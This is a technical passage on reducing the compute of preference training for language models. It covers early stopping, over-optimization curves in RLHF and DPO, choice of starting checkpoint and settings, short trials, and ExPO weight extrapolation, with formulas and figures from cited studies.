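The most direct way to cut the compute of a preference training run is to train for fewer steps. This need not reduce quality, because the best checkpoint often comes well before the end of the run.

Early stopping means checking a signal during a run and ending the run once the signal stops improving. Most rules include a patience setting, which ends training after a fixed number of consecutive checks without a new best, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. A developer can instead plan a shorter run from the outset, with a learning-rate schedule to match. Both approaches save training compute. Post-hoc selection means training to the planned end and then picking the best saved checkpoint. It can recover a model from before later steps made it worse, but it doesn't save training compute, and evaluating the candidates uses additional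 compute.

Stopping a long run after a quarter of its steps produces a different model from a run planned at that length, even though both use the same compute. Many recipes lower the learning rate from its peak to zero along half a cosine wave. A quarter of the way through, the rate is still at 85% of its peak, and the steps so far account for 47.5% of the full run's summed learning rate. A run planned at a quarter of the length decays to zero, and its summed learning rate is only 25% of the full run's. Since AdamW's steps scale with the learning rate, the stopped model may have moved nearly twice as far from its starting weights as the planned one. If quality peaks a quarter of the way through a cosine run, the planned run to try next is therefore nearly half as long as the original.

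A metric that works for choosing a checkpoint after training can still fail as a stopping rule. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò et al., 2026) compared the two uses on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When training ran to the end, choosing the checkpoint by the target metric, such as accuracy, often worked at least as well as choosing it by validation loss. With patience-based stopping, which ends training after a set number of epochs without improvement, the target metric could do worse. One likely reason is that accuracy moves in jumps and can stay flat for several epochs, long enough to trigger a stop. The study used image networks and small classifiers, so its results may not carry over to language models, but win rates measured on a few hundred prompts also move in jumps.

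### The over-optimization curve

An earlier model can be better because of over-optimization. Measuring its effect on answer quality with human raters would take a very large number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels. The team then trained a language model against a proxy with reinforcement learning and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This curve fitted the gold score:

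R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

KL is the divergence of the trained model from the starting one, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d* = e^(α/β − 1), where R(d*) = β·d*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 standard deviations of the gold score, at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 (a KL of about 20). It falls back to zero at d = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2.

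The curve is fairly flat near its peak. For any α and β, the gain at c times the peak's distance is c(1 − log c) times the peak gain, which is 85% at half the distance, 60% at a quarter and 61% at twice the distance. Gao and colleagues also found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. On this curve, a run that stops after half the steps needed to reach the peak therefore keeps about 85% of the peak gain. The figure for a quarter is less reliable, because the formula has an infinite slope at zero and probably fails there.

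For quality to fall as the proxy score rises, the proxy has to be systematically wrong on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise alone is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would still bring half a point of true reward on average.

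Larger proxies had a lower β and nearly the same α, so the peak occurs at a higher KL. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL at the peak, from 20 to 41. The size of the language model mattered much less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given KL, so its effect resembled early stopping. However, it doesn't save the same compute, because training still uses compute at every step after the penalty has halted progress.

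More preference data also moves the limit outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward among answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about log(pM), moving further from the starting model brings no gain and risks over-optimization. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times the data roughly doubles the useful budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

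In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, gains grew about as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, √log M fitted with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M and 0.803 for √M, so the evidence for logarithmic growth is much stronger than for growth with √M. But the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training it. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL than selection does for the same gain, so log M can't be used to decide the KL at which a training run should stop.

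### Over-optimization in DPO

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC-HF, each with seven values of the KL coefficient β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

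For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models with a loose KL constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of the first epoch and then got worse. The evaluations covered only a few checkpoints per epoch, so the true peak may be somewhat earlier or later. A run like Zephyr's that stopped a quarter of the way through the epoch would take about 120 steps instead of 478 and about 3 GPU-hours instead of 12.

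That saving is not always available. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted the DPO-type results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well, so the hump is better established than its exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which compares two fixed answers to each prompt and doesn't constrain the probability of any other answer. The loss allows both answers to become less likely. When they do, the probability they lose goes to other answers, and the data contains no information about whether those are good.

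The peak came much later in more recent experiments. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, ran DPO on UltraFeedback with SFT checkpoints of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices, with β at 0.1. After each epoch they measured the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. For every model, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

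Quality peaked anywhere from a quarter of an epoch to a few epochs into training in these studies, so no fixed stopping point would suit them all. The studies differ in data, model, β and the number of weights trained, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Each new recipe needs its own measurement of where quality peaks.

### Why validation loss misleads

The DPO loss on held-out pairs takes the least compute to measure because it needs only forward passes. However, Barla and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher validation loss tended to have better win rates, and that stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse model.

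Held-out loss can rise even when the model ranks pairs as accurately as before. Suppose a model ranks 7 of 10 held-out pairs correctly with a margin of 1, and the other 3 incorrectly with a margin of −1. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31 = 0.61. If training then triples every margin, the rankings stay the same, but the loss becomes 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.05 = 0.95, higher than the 0.69 of an untrained model. Because preference labels are noisy, the model will always get some pairs wrong, and the loss on those pairs grows as it becomes more confident. Meanwhile, the model's own answers may be improving, which the held-out loss doesn't measure because other models wrote the answers in those pairs.

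Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between the loss and the win rate either. Loss and accuracy can also diverge in supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with search tools, using differently shortened versions of the same transcripts. For two of the versions, the validation loss was almost the same, rising from about 0.65 at step 600 to about 0.75 near the end. Over the same period, accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 50.0% to 45.1% for one and rose from 47.7% to 48.1% for the other. With about 1,100 questions, the small rise could easily be chance, but a stopping rule based on loss would have treated the two runs alike. For their DPO runs, Chen and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps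 and chose one by its accuracy on development questions instead.

### The cost of checking answer quality during training

A developer can monitor the win rate during training by pausing at intervals, sampling answers to a few hundred prompts, and having a reward model or a judge score them. Barla and colleagues did much the same after every epoch, and they report each method at its best epoch when comparing their own with two rivals. Yet they conclude from the failure of validation loss that "early-stopping is not an option", because nobody can monitor the win rate during training, a premise that is too strong. Early stopping reduces total compute if the checks use less than they save.

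Their figures give a high estimate of the time needed for checking. Generating and judging 805 answers with the 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on a GH200 GPU or 1.25 hours on an A100, while an epoch of training took 3.61 hours. One full check therefore takes 14% to 35% as long as an epoch. Checking four times an epoch would add at least 55% to the run time, which could easily cancel the saving from stopping early.

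Much of that computation is avoidable. The timing is for a method that runs several adapters at every token, and the judge is nearly nine times the size of the model being tested. If prompts average 150 tokens and answers 500, a judge that processes two answers does over 90% of the arithmetic. A reward model the same size as the trained model needs to process only one answer.

Each check on 400 prompts involves 260,000 tokens. Generating a token takes 2N operations and scoring it takes another 2N, so a check uses about 0.24% as many operations as the Zephyr run. If generation is ten times less efficient than training, each check takes about 1.3% of the run's time, or roughly 10 GPU-minutes out of 12 GPU-hours.

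Patience uses more compute than the checks do. If quality peaks at the third check in a Zephyr-sized run with a check every 48 steps and a patience of two, training continues for another 96 steps, to the fifth check, halfway through the run.

| Way of ending the run | Training, GPU-hours | Checks, GPU-hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, no checks | 12.0 | 0 | none |
| Early stopping, reward model of the same size | 6.0 | 0.8 | 43% |
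| Early stopping, 70-billion-parameter judge on an A100 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Stopping exactly at the peak, if it were known | 3.6 | 0 | 70% |

A patience of one, which stops the run at the first check without improvement, would save more compute but would often stop the run because of noise. Barla and colleagues report standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points with 805 prompts, and at 400 prompts the error is about 1.4 times as large. A drop of two points between neighbouring checkpoints may therefore be noise. Reusing the same prompts at every check makes the comparison more reliable, because a hard prompt lowers both scores. The final score should come from different prompts, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance.

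Early stopping is an option for ordinary chat models, although it saves less compute than the position of the performance peak suggests. It is harder to justify for agents. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, one of the cheaper models used about 14,700 tokens per question, so evaluating a single checkpoint on all four benchmarks took about 16 million tokens, roughly 60 times as many as the check on 400 chat answers. This limited them to testing four checkpoints per run.

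Barla and colleagues propose an alternative, PEPO, which trains several adapters on separate parts of the data. At each token it takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With enough adapters, the win rate rose and then held steady, so there is no need to find a peak. PEPO saves no training compute, since four adapters took 0.90 hours each per epoch, about the same total as the 3.61 hours for a single adapter. Every adapter also has to run whenever the model answers. The paper's proof needs far more adapters than the two to four used in the experiments. Even for one prompt with 20 possible answers and a 10% chance of failure, it requires 30.

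### When the scorer also supplied the training signal

This method works only if the reward model that scores the samples is different from the one that RLHF trains against. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a rule that stopped training when the proxy score fell would have let the run continue well into the gold score's decline. Using a second reward model adds little compute in RLHF, because the training loop already generates the answers and the second model only has to score a few hundred of them.

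DPO does not use a reward model during training, but a scorer trained on the same preference pairs may share the trained model's mistakes. For instance, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback may give high scores to the same long answers that DPO is training the model to write. Gao and colleagues warn that real reward models are substantially correlated, so even separate training data does not guarantee independence. A sensible precaution is to record answer length at every check and distrust any gain that comes with a steady increase in length.

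### Signals from the training log

DPO software usually logs three other numbers: the average margin, the accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin), and the reward of the chosen answer. This reward is the answer's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model, usually multiplied by β. These numbers require no extra computation on training batches and only forward passes on held-out pairs.

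Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared them across 16 DPO configurations of a 9-billion-parameter model. The benchmark has 375 customer-service tasks in which the model must use tools correctly. The training data was 161 pairs of actions from the model's own successful and failed attempts. Three of the configurations show the pattern:

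| Steps | β | Learning rate | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 5×10⁻⁶ | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| 150 | 0.20 | 5×10⁻⁶ | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.15 | 8×10⁻⁶ | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

The margin rose as results got worse, so training until it stopped rising would take too long. Accuracy was highest in the worst configuration. Only the chosen reward tracked the outcome. Tang found the same across all 16 configurations, with the model improving when the chosen reward was positive and getting worse when it was negative.

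The evidence is limited because it covers one model and very few pairs, with no error bars. The 16 configurations are also separate runs, not checkpoints of a single run. The first two rows come closest to testing early stopping because they differ only in the number of steps. With eight pairs per step, 100 steps is already about five passes over the data, far more than in a typical DPO run.

There is also a strong reason not to treat zero as a general threshold. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference model has often had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. In that case

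average of log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

and since KL is never negative, the average chosen reward can only go down as the model moves away from the reference. In their runs, the win rate first improved while the chosen reward was falling, and dropped only later. A rule that stopped at the first negative value would have ended training almost at once.

The two results are compatible. In the tool-use data, the chosen actions came only from successful attempts, so a model that learns to succeed more often can give those actions a higher probability than the reference model does. Before relying on the sign of the chosen reward, a developer should check whether the reference model was trained on the chosen answers. If it was, a falling chosen reward mostly measures how far the model has moved from the reference.

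Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between win rate and accuracy on preference pairs not used in training for DPO and SLiC-HF, even though accuracy seems a more natural test of what DPO has learned than validation loss. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures and disappeared among models of the same size. Both accuracy and validation loss are weakened by using fixed pairs, because the model's own answers drift away from them during training. Sampling pairs from the current model would avoid this, but someone would have to label them, and scoring the answers directly is simpler.

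KL divergence from the reference model has a clearer link to quality. As it grows, quality rises and then falls, in both reinforcement learning and DPO-type training. Estimating it also takes little compute, because a few hundred sampled answers are enough and they don't need to be scored. But the KL at which quality peaks depends on the method and on how good the reward model is, so KL is of little use for deciding when to stop until someone has measured quality along at least one run.

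Post-hoc checkpoint selection can save compute for teams that repeat similar runs. The team trains the first run to completion and scores its checkpoints to find the KL divergence at which quality peaked. Later runs with the same loss and similar data can stop near that KL, with one quality check to confirm it. This avoids most of the extra compute that patience-based early stopping uses.

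## Choosing the starting checkpoint and the training settings

Most alignment projects train many models and keep one. Mahadik and colleagues ran DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model with 18 combinations of learning rate and β, which took 1,787 H100-hours in total, or about 100 per run. A developer who ran the same search to get one good model would use about 1,700 of those hours on models they then discarded. Developers can do fewer full runs if they can predict how a run will turn out before it finishes, or even before it starts.

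Suppose a developer wants to compare 16 combinations of settings. Training them all to the end takes 16 full runs. Stopping each at 20% takes the compute of 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 full runs, and finishing the best one adds 0.8, for a total of 4. Resuming the best run requires its saved optimizer state, which with AdamW is about 84 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Retraining it from the start doesn't need that state but raises the total to 4.2.

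Finishing only the run that leads early is risky. A developer can instead finish the top three, or use successive halving, which repeatedly drops the weaker half of the runs. With 16 starting runs and cuts at 20%, 40% and 80% of training, halving uses the compute of 3.2 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 6.8 full runs.

Every comparison also needs an evaluation. In the main experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, evaluating one checkpoint of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 4% of the compute of a full run. On UltraFeedback, where the runs were much shorter, it took about 16%. (Both figures assume that every saved checkpoint went through every test.)

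| Way of comparing 16 configurations | Training only | With evaluation at 4% | With evaluation at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all to the end | 16.0 runs | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| Stop all at 20%, finish one | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Stop all at 20%, finish three | 5.6 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Successive halving | 6.8 | 7.9 | 11.5 |

### The starting checkpoint is also the reference

DPO normally uses the SFT checkpoint twice, as the starting model and as the frozen reference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, rearrange the loss to isolate the effect of the reference. Let

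γ_π = log[ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ],

which is positive when a model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

−log σ( β·(γ_θ − γ_ref) ).

The loss falls as γ_θ rises above γ_ref, whether or not γ_θ is above zero. Kim and colleagues measured an average γ_ref of −38.6 on UltraFeedback for a 10.7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint. With β at 0.1, a pair with that value must reach a margin m of 3.86 before the trained model ranks it correctly. By then the factor σ(−m), which scales the pair's gradient, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02, so training can almost stop on a pair that the model still ranks wrongly.

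*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that reference models rarely rank the pairs in common preference datasets accurately, even though many had probably trained on the chosen answers. Length may explain part of this, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. The chosen answers in UltraFeedback are on average 42 tokens longer than the rejected ones, so a drop of about 0.9 in log-probability per extra token would be enough to produce −38.6.

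Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the reference model by changing only that model and keeping the starting weights fixed. For two 7-billion-parameter models, DPO raised the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks by 2.0 to 4.3 points, depending on the reference. The best reference for both was another 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO. Using a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model as the reference gave a lower score than using the ordinary SFT checkpoint for one of the two models.

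sDPO splits the preference data into stages and uses the model from each stage as the reference model for the next stage. It scored 74.3, compared with 72.7 for ordinary DPO on the same data. But when the data was split at random instead of with the easier dataset first, sDPO scored only 72.6. Updating the reference model doesn't seem to be enough to produce the gain, and the order of the data may matter more.

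### Why the lowest validation loss can be a bad choice

SFT usually produces several checkpoints, and a common practice is to keep the one with the lowest validation loss. That loss depends on the probability the model assigns to a set of good answers, but not on the probability it assigns to rejected ones. Suppose checkpoint A gives the chosen answer to a prompt a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −95, while checkpoint B gives them −110 and −120. A has the lower loss even though it ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, while B ranks them correctly.

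In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the minimum-loss checkpoint is often a poor starting point for preference alignment because imitating answers conflicts with distinguishing better answers from worse ones. They propose RewardRank, a score that estimates, without any training, how well a candidate checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective. The developer uses the best-scoring candidate as both the starting model and the reference model.

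Scoring a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 1,000 preference pairs takes about 0.4% as many operations as the Zephyr DPO run. Scoring ten candidates would therefore take about 4% of the compute of one run, while training from all ten would take ten runs.

With the Zephyr recipe, Li and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 67.6% in length-controlled win rate over baselines. When win rates are low, a large relative gain can be a small absolute one. For example, a 67.6% gain would raise a win rate of 10% to 16.8%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points. The reported figure is also the largest gain they found, and an unusually bad baseline checkpoint would inflate it.

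The pairs used for scoring must be ones that no candidate has trained on, because a candidate that had trained on them would look far better prepared than it was. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the average γ of Kim and colleagues' model on that dataset rose from −25 to +84, which they attribute to overfitting.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss is also a weak baseline. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares ways of choosing among the 10 to 31 checkpoints of finished SFT runs, mostly on mathematics. Across 75 runs, the lowest-loss checkpoint was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers on about 310 validation examples did better than choosing by loss, but its measured advantage over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval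 from −0.33 to +0.35.

It is easy to overestimate the gain from searching for a better checkpoint. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 on the other half. They measured accuracy straight after SFT, so a rule designed for the next stage, like RewardRank, could still do better. But such a rule should have to beat the last checkpoint, which takes no compute to select.

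For agents, picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can end SFT much too soon. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that solved the most development tasks always came from the third epoch or later.

The SFT learning rate also matters. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that lowering it raised win rates by up to 6 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. Mahadik and colleagues found that no single SFT learning rate was best across model sizes, but the highest one they tried was consistently bad. However, they scored those models before DPO and left tuning the two stages together to later work.

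### Choosing a start for reinforcement learning

The same mismatch appears when RLVR follows SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with both stages, using over a million A100-hours. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same SFT examples for more epochs often raised the SFT score but left less to gain from reinforcement learning. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this repetition lowered the final result.

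A better predictor was pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for any k up to n is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that solves a problem 4 times in 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, one model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The second model has a lower pass@1 but far more room to improve, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong.

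Kang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each predictor's ranking of SFT models with the models' ranking after reinforcement learning. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When the SFT runs differed in the number of examples and epochs, it was 0.75 to 0.78 for pass@1 and 0.92 to 0.95 for pass@64. When the runs used different selections of training data, it was about 0.7 for pass@1 and 0.94 to 0.98 for pass@64.

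Measuring pass@64 takes extra compute, since it involved sampling 256 answers to each problem. But the reinforcement learning runs took up to five days each, and every recipe was repeated at least four times. Loss on held-out SFT examples needs no sampling and did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, although it only works for comparing candidates trained on the same dataset.

That last result seems to conflict with the case against validation loss, probably because the candidates differed more. Some had trained for so many epochs that their held-out loss rose sharply, and a very high loss is a good sign of an overtrained model. Kang and colleagues recommend discarding candidates with both low accuracy and high loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Loss may still be a poor guide to the best of several reasonable checkpoints. Kang and colleagues didn't test whether either predictor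 works for DPO.

### What a bad configuration costs

After choosing the starting checkpoint, the main DPO settings to choose are the learning rate and β. In October 2026, Mahadik and colleagues published a large study of both, covering Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models. Their main runs made one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs, in 2,031 steps. They evaluated the models on four chat benchmarks scored by a language model and seven benchmarks with fixed answers.

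Poor settings can wipe out the benefit of DPO. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best configuration scored 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 points, but the worst configurations scored below that checkpoint.

To compare selection methods, Mahadik and colleagues use normalised regret. They put each benchmark on a common scale and average the scores into a single number Z for each configuration. The regret of choosing configuration i is

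regret_i = (Z_best − Z_i) / (Z_best − Z_worst).

Regret is 0 for the best configuration in the grid and 1 for the worst. On a grid spanning 295 Elo points, a regret of 0.145 would mean losing 43 points, so the chosen model would win about 44% of comparisons with the best one. Regret depends on the grid, so adding a configuration much worse than the rest lowers the regret of all the others except the best.

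Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53 across all benchmarks, about halfway between the best and worst configurations. This is partly because β appears in the DPO loss, so losses at different β are on different scales. But validation loss was also unreliable for comparing learning rates at a fixed β, where its correlation with the overall score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

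Accuracy on preference pairs avoids the scale problem, because multiplying a margin by β doesn't change its sign. It also doesn't require generating answers. In the tests by Mahadik and colleagues, accuracy on training pairs ranked learning rates almost perfectly at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. At the larger sizes the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11, so testing only small models would have made this shortcut look reliable.

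Generated answers are a better basis for choosing a configuration, but the choice of benchmark still matters. The best configurations were mostly the same across chat benchmarks but often differed across static ones. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for which AlpacaEval's ranking correlated negatively with those of all three other chat benchmarks. This is a reason for caution about the many results on reducing alignment compute that rest on AlpacaEval alone.

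### Carrying settings from one model to another

DPO settings tuned on a small model often fail on a large one, so reusing them, which would save a great deal of compute, is unreliable. The table shows the best learning rates that Mahadik and colleagues found for Qwen3.

| Model size | Best learning rate, chat benchmarks | Best learning rate, static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻⁶ |
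| 1.7 billion | 4×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ |
| 4 billion | 4×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| 8 billion | 4×10⁻⁷ | 4×10⁻⁶ |
| 14 billion | 4×10⁻⁷ | 4×10⁻⁶ |

On chat, larger models did best with lower learning rates. Several of the best values are at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside it. Among nine configurations tested at every model size, the two smallest models ranked the configurations similarly by chat performance, as did the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative.

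Settings that work well for one model can fail on another close to it in size. The same configuration was best overall for the 0.6-billion- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, but using it on the 4-billion model gave a regret of 0.997, almost the worst possible. On the 8-billion model, its regret was only 0.287. Settings also did not transfer reliably between Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size.

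Changing the dataset caused just as much trouble. The configuration that was best on the main dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. The difference in run length may be part of the reason. At those sizes, the best of the nine learning rates was 10⁻⁶ on the main dataset, with 2,031 steps, and 4×10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback, with 469 steps. The product of learning rate and steps is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.0020 and 0.0019. This explanation is tentative, because the match is looser at 4 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback value is the highest rate tested. If it holds, a developer moving to a dataset a quarter of the size could start by trying four times the learning rate.

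The ranking of training methods can also change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested several methods on school mathematics problems. SimPO, a loss that needs no reference model, was the worst of five at 1.5 billion parameters, scoring 38.7% against DPO's 49.1%. At 7 billion parameters it was the best, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

Untuned settings may have contributed to that reversal. SimPO multiplies β by the average log-probability per token, not the total, and Li used a β of 0.1 with a target margin of 0.5. To reach that target, the chosen answer's tokens must be, on average, about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, so training keeps widening the gap long after the model has learned the preference.

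In the same paper, none of 19 variants of the DPO loss beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin in 100 runs at 1.5 billion parameters. So trying more learning rates is probably a better use of compute than trying more losses.

### How far to trust a short trial

Since settings transfer so poorly, the alternative is to run short trials on the target model. For the Llama models, Mahadik and colleagues checked which of nine configurations was ahead at step 400, about 20% of the run. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, that configuration also finished best; random guessing would get both right about once in 81 attempts. At 1 billion parameters, the configuration ahead at step 400 had a final regret of 0.145, and the one that finished best didn't take the lead until step 1,400.

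For Qwen3, the overall ranking at 30% of the run correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smallest sizes, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 14-billion one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, picking the leader at that point gave zero regret, while settings borrowed from the 1.7-billion one were nearly the worst available.

The learning-rate schedule helps explain why a short trial works so well. The rate rises over the first 10% of steps and then falls linearly to zero. A run has used 29% of its summed learning rate by 20% of the steps and 46% by 30%, so a trial stopped at 30% may already have made nearly half of the full run's change to the weights.

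As with early stopping, this only holds if the trial is the first part of a full run. A separate run planned at a fifth of the length would probably favour learning rates that are too high for the full run. Even a truncated full run may favour high rates somewhat, because runs at those rates have moved further by the time of the comparison and may only over-optimize later.

Noise also limits how reliable these rankings are. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's configurations at 20% of the run had a correlation of 0.08 with the final ranking, rising to 0.72 at 30%. At 0.6 billion parameters, two judges' rankings of the finished configurations had a correlation of −0.27, compared with at least 0.90 at every larger size. When the models' answers differ little, more training compute won't make the ranking reliable, but more prompts or another judge might.

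Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one random seed. This matters more for choosing settings to reuse than for deciding which run to finish, since a run that does well by chance still produces a good model. In Li's experiments, five DPO runs that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, which could easily change the ranking of two similar configurations.

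These results favour dropping the clearly bad configurations early and keeping several of the rest. Mahadik and colleagues tested ASHA, a form of successive halving that automates this, in simulations based on their recorded runs. With a budget equal to about 16 full runs, and under one model of the recorded data, ASHA clearly beat random search at 14 billion parameters but did not beat it at 8 billion. With a budget of about two full runs, no search method beat random choice, because the budget ran out before the methods had enough data to identify good configurations.

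Short trials are riskier in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model that improved fastest at first did not always finish best, and they conclude that stopping runs early is generally a poor way to choose between starting models. A model that SFT made accurate but repetitive could lead for the first few hundred steps, then run out of problems it solves only some of the time. Measuring pass@64 before reinforcement learning starts would reveal that weakness.

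## Extrapolating from a partly trained model

Short trials and successive halving still require at least one full training run. Extrapolation is meant to avoid most of that run. The developer trains for a fraction of the planned steps, measures how the weights have moved, and then moves them further in the same direction without computing another gradient.

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, called ExPO (model extrapolation), mainly as a way to improve finished models. The revised paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (ACL 2025), puts the saving in training compute first.

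### The formula

Let θ_0 be the SFT checkpoint and θ_1 a model that has had some preference training from that checkpoint. The extrapolated model is

θ_2 = θ_1 + α·(θ_1 − θ_0) = θ_1 + α·Δθ,

where α is a positive number that sets the length of the extrapolation. Every weight gets the same α. If training moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0201 and α is 2.5, the new value is 0.02035. For a 7-billion-parameter model this takes about 21 billion operations, one and a half times as many as the model needs to process a single token.

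The idea came from the finding that a blend of an SFT checkpoint and its aligned model usually scores between the two. Zheng and colleagues asked whether the aligned model (θ_1) might itself be a blend of the SFT checkpoint (θ_0) and a better model that nobody had trained (θ_2). If θ_1 = (1 − γ)·θ_0 + γ·θ_2, then α = 1/γ − 1. Choosing an α of 2.5 therefore means assuming that training has covered 29% of the distance from θ_0 to θ_2.

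Rounding can cancel the effect of a small α on some weights. Suppose training moved a BF16 weight by one step, the smallest change the format can represent at that size. With α at 0.3, the extrapolated value lies 1.3 steps from the start, and rounding to BF16 returns it to one step, where training left it. Any α below 0.5 has no effect on such a weight. A developer can avoid this by running the extrapolated model in a finer format, such as FP16.

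### The argument for extrapolating

Write Q(θ) for how well a model's answers match people's preferences. The case for ExPO then has three steps:

1. Preference training changes the weights so little that Q is roughly linear near the SFT checkpoint.
2. Q rose between θ_0 and θ_1.
3. So Q is still rising at θ_1, and moving a little further along the same line raises it again.

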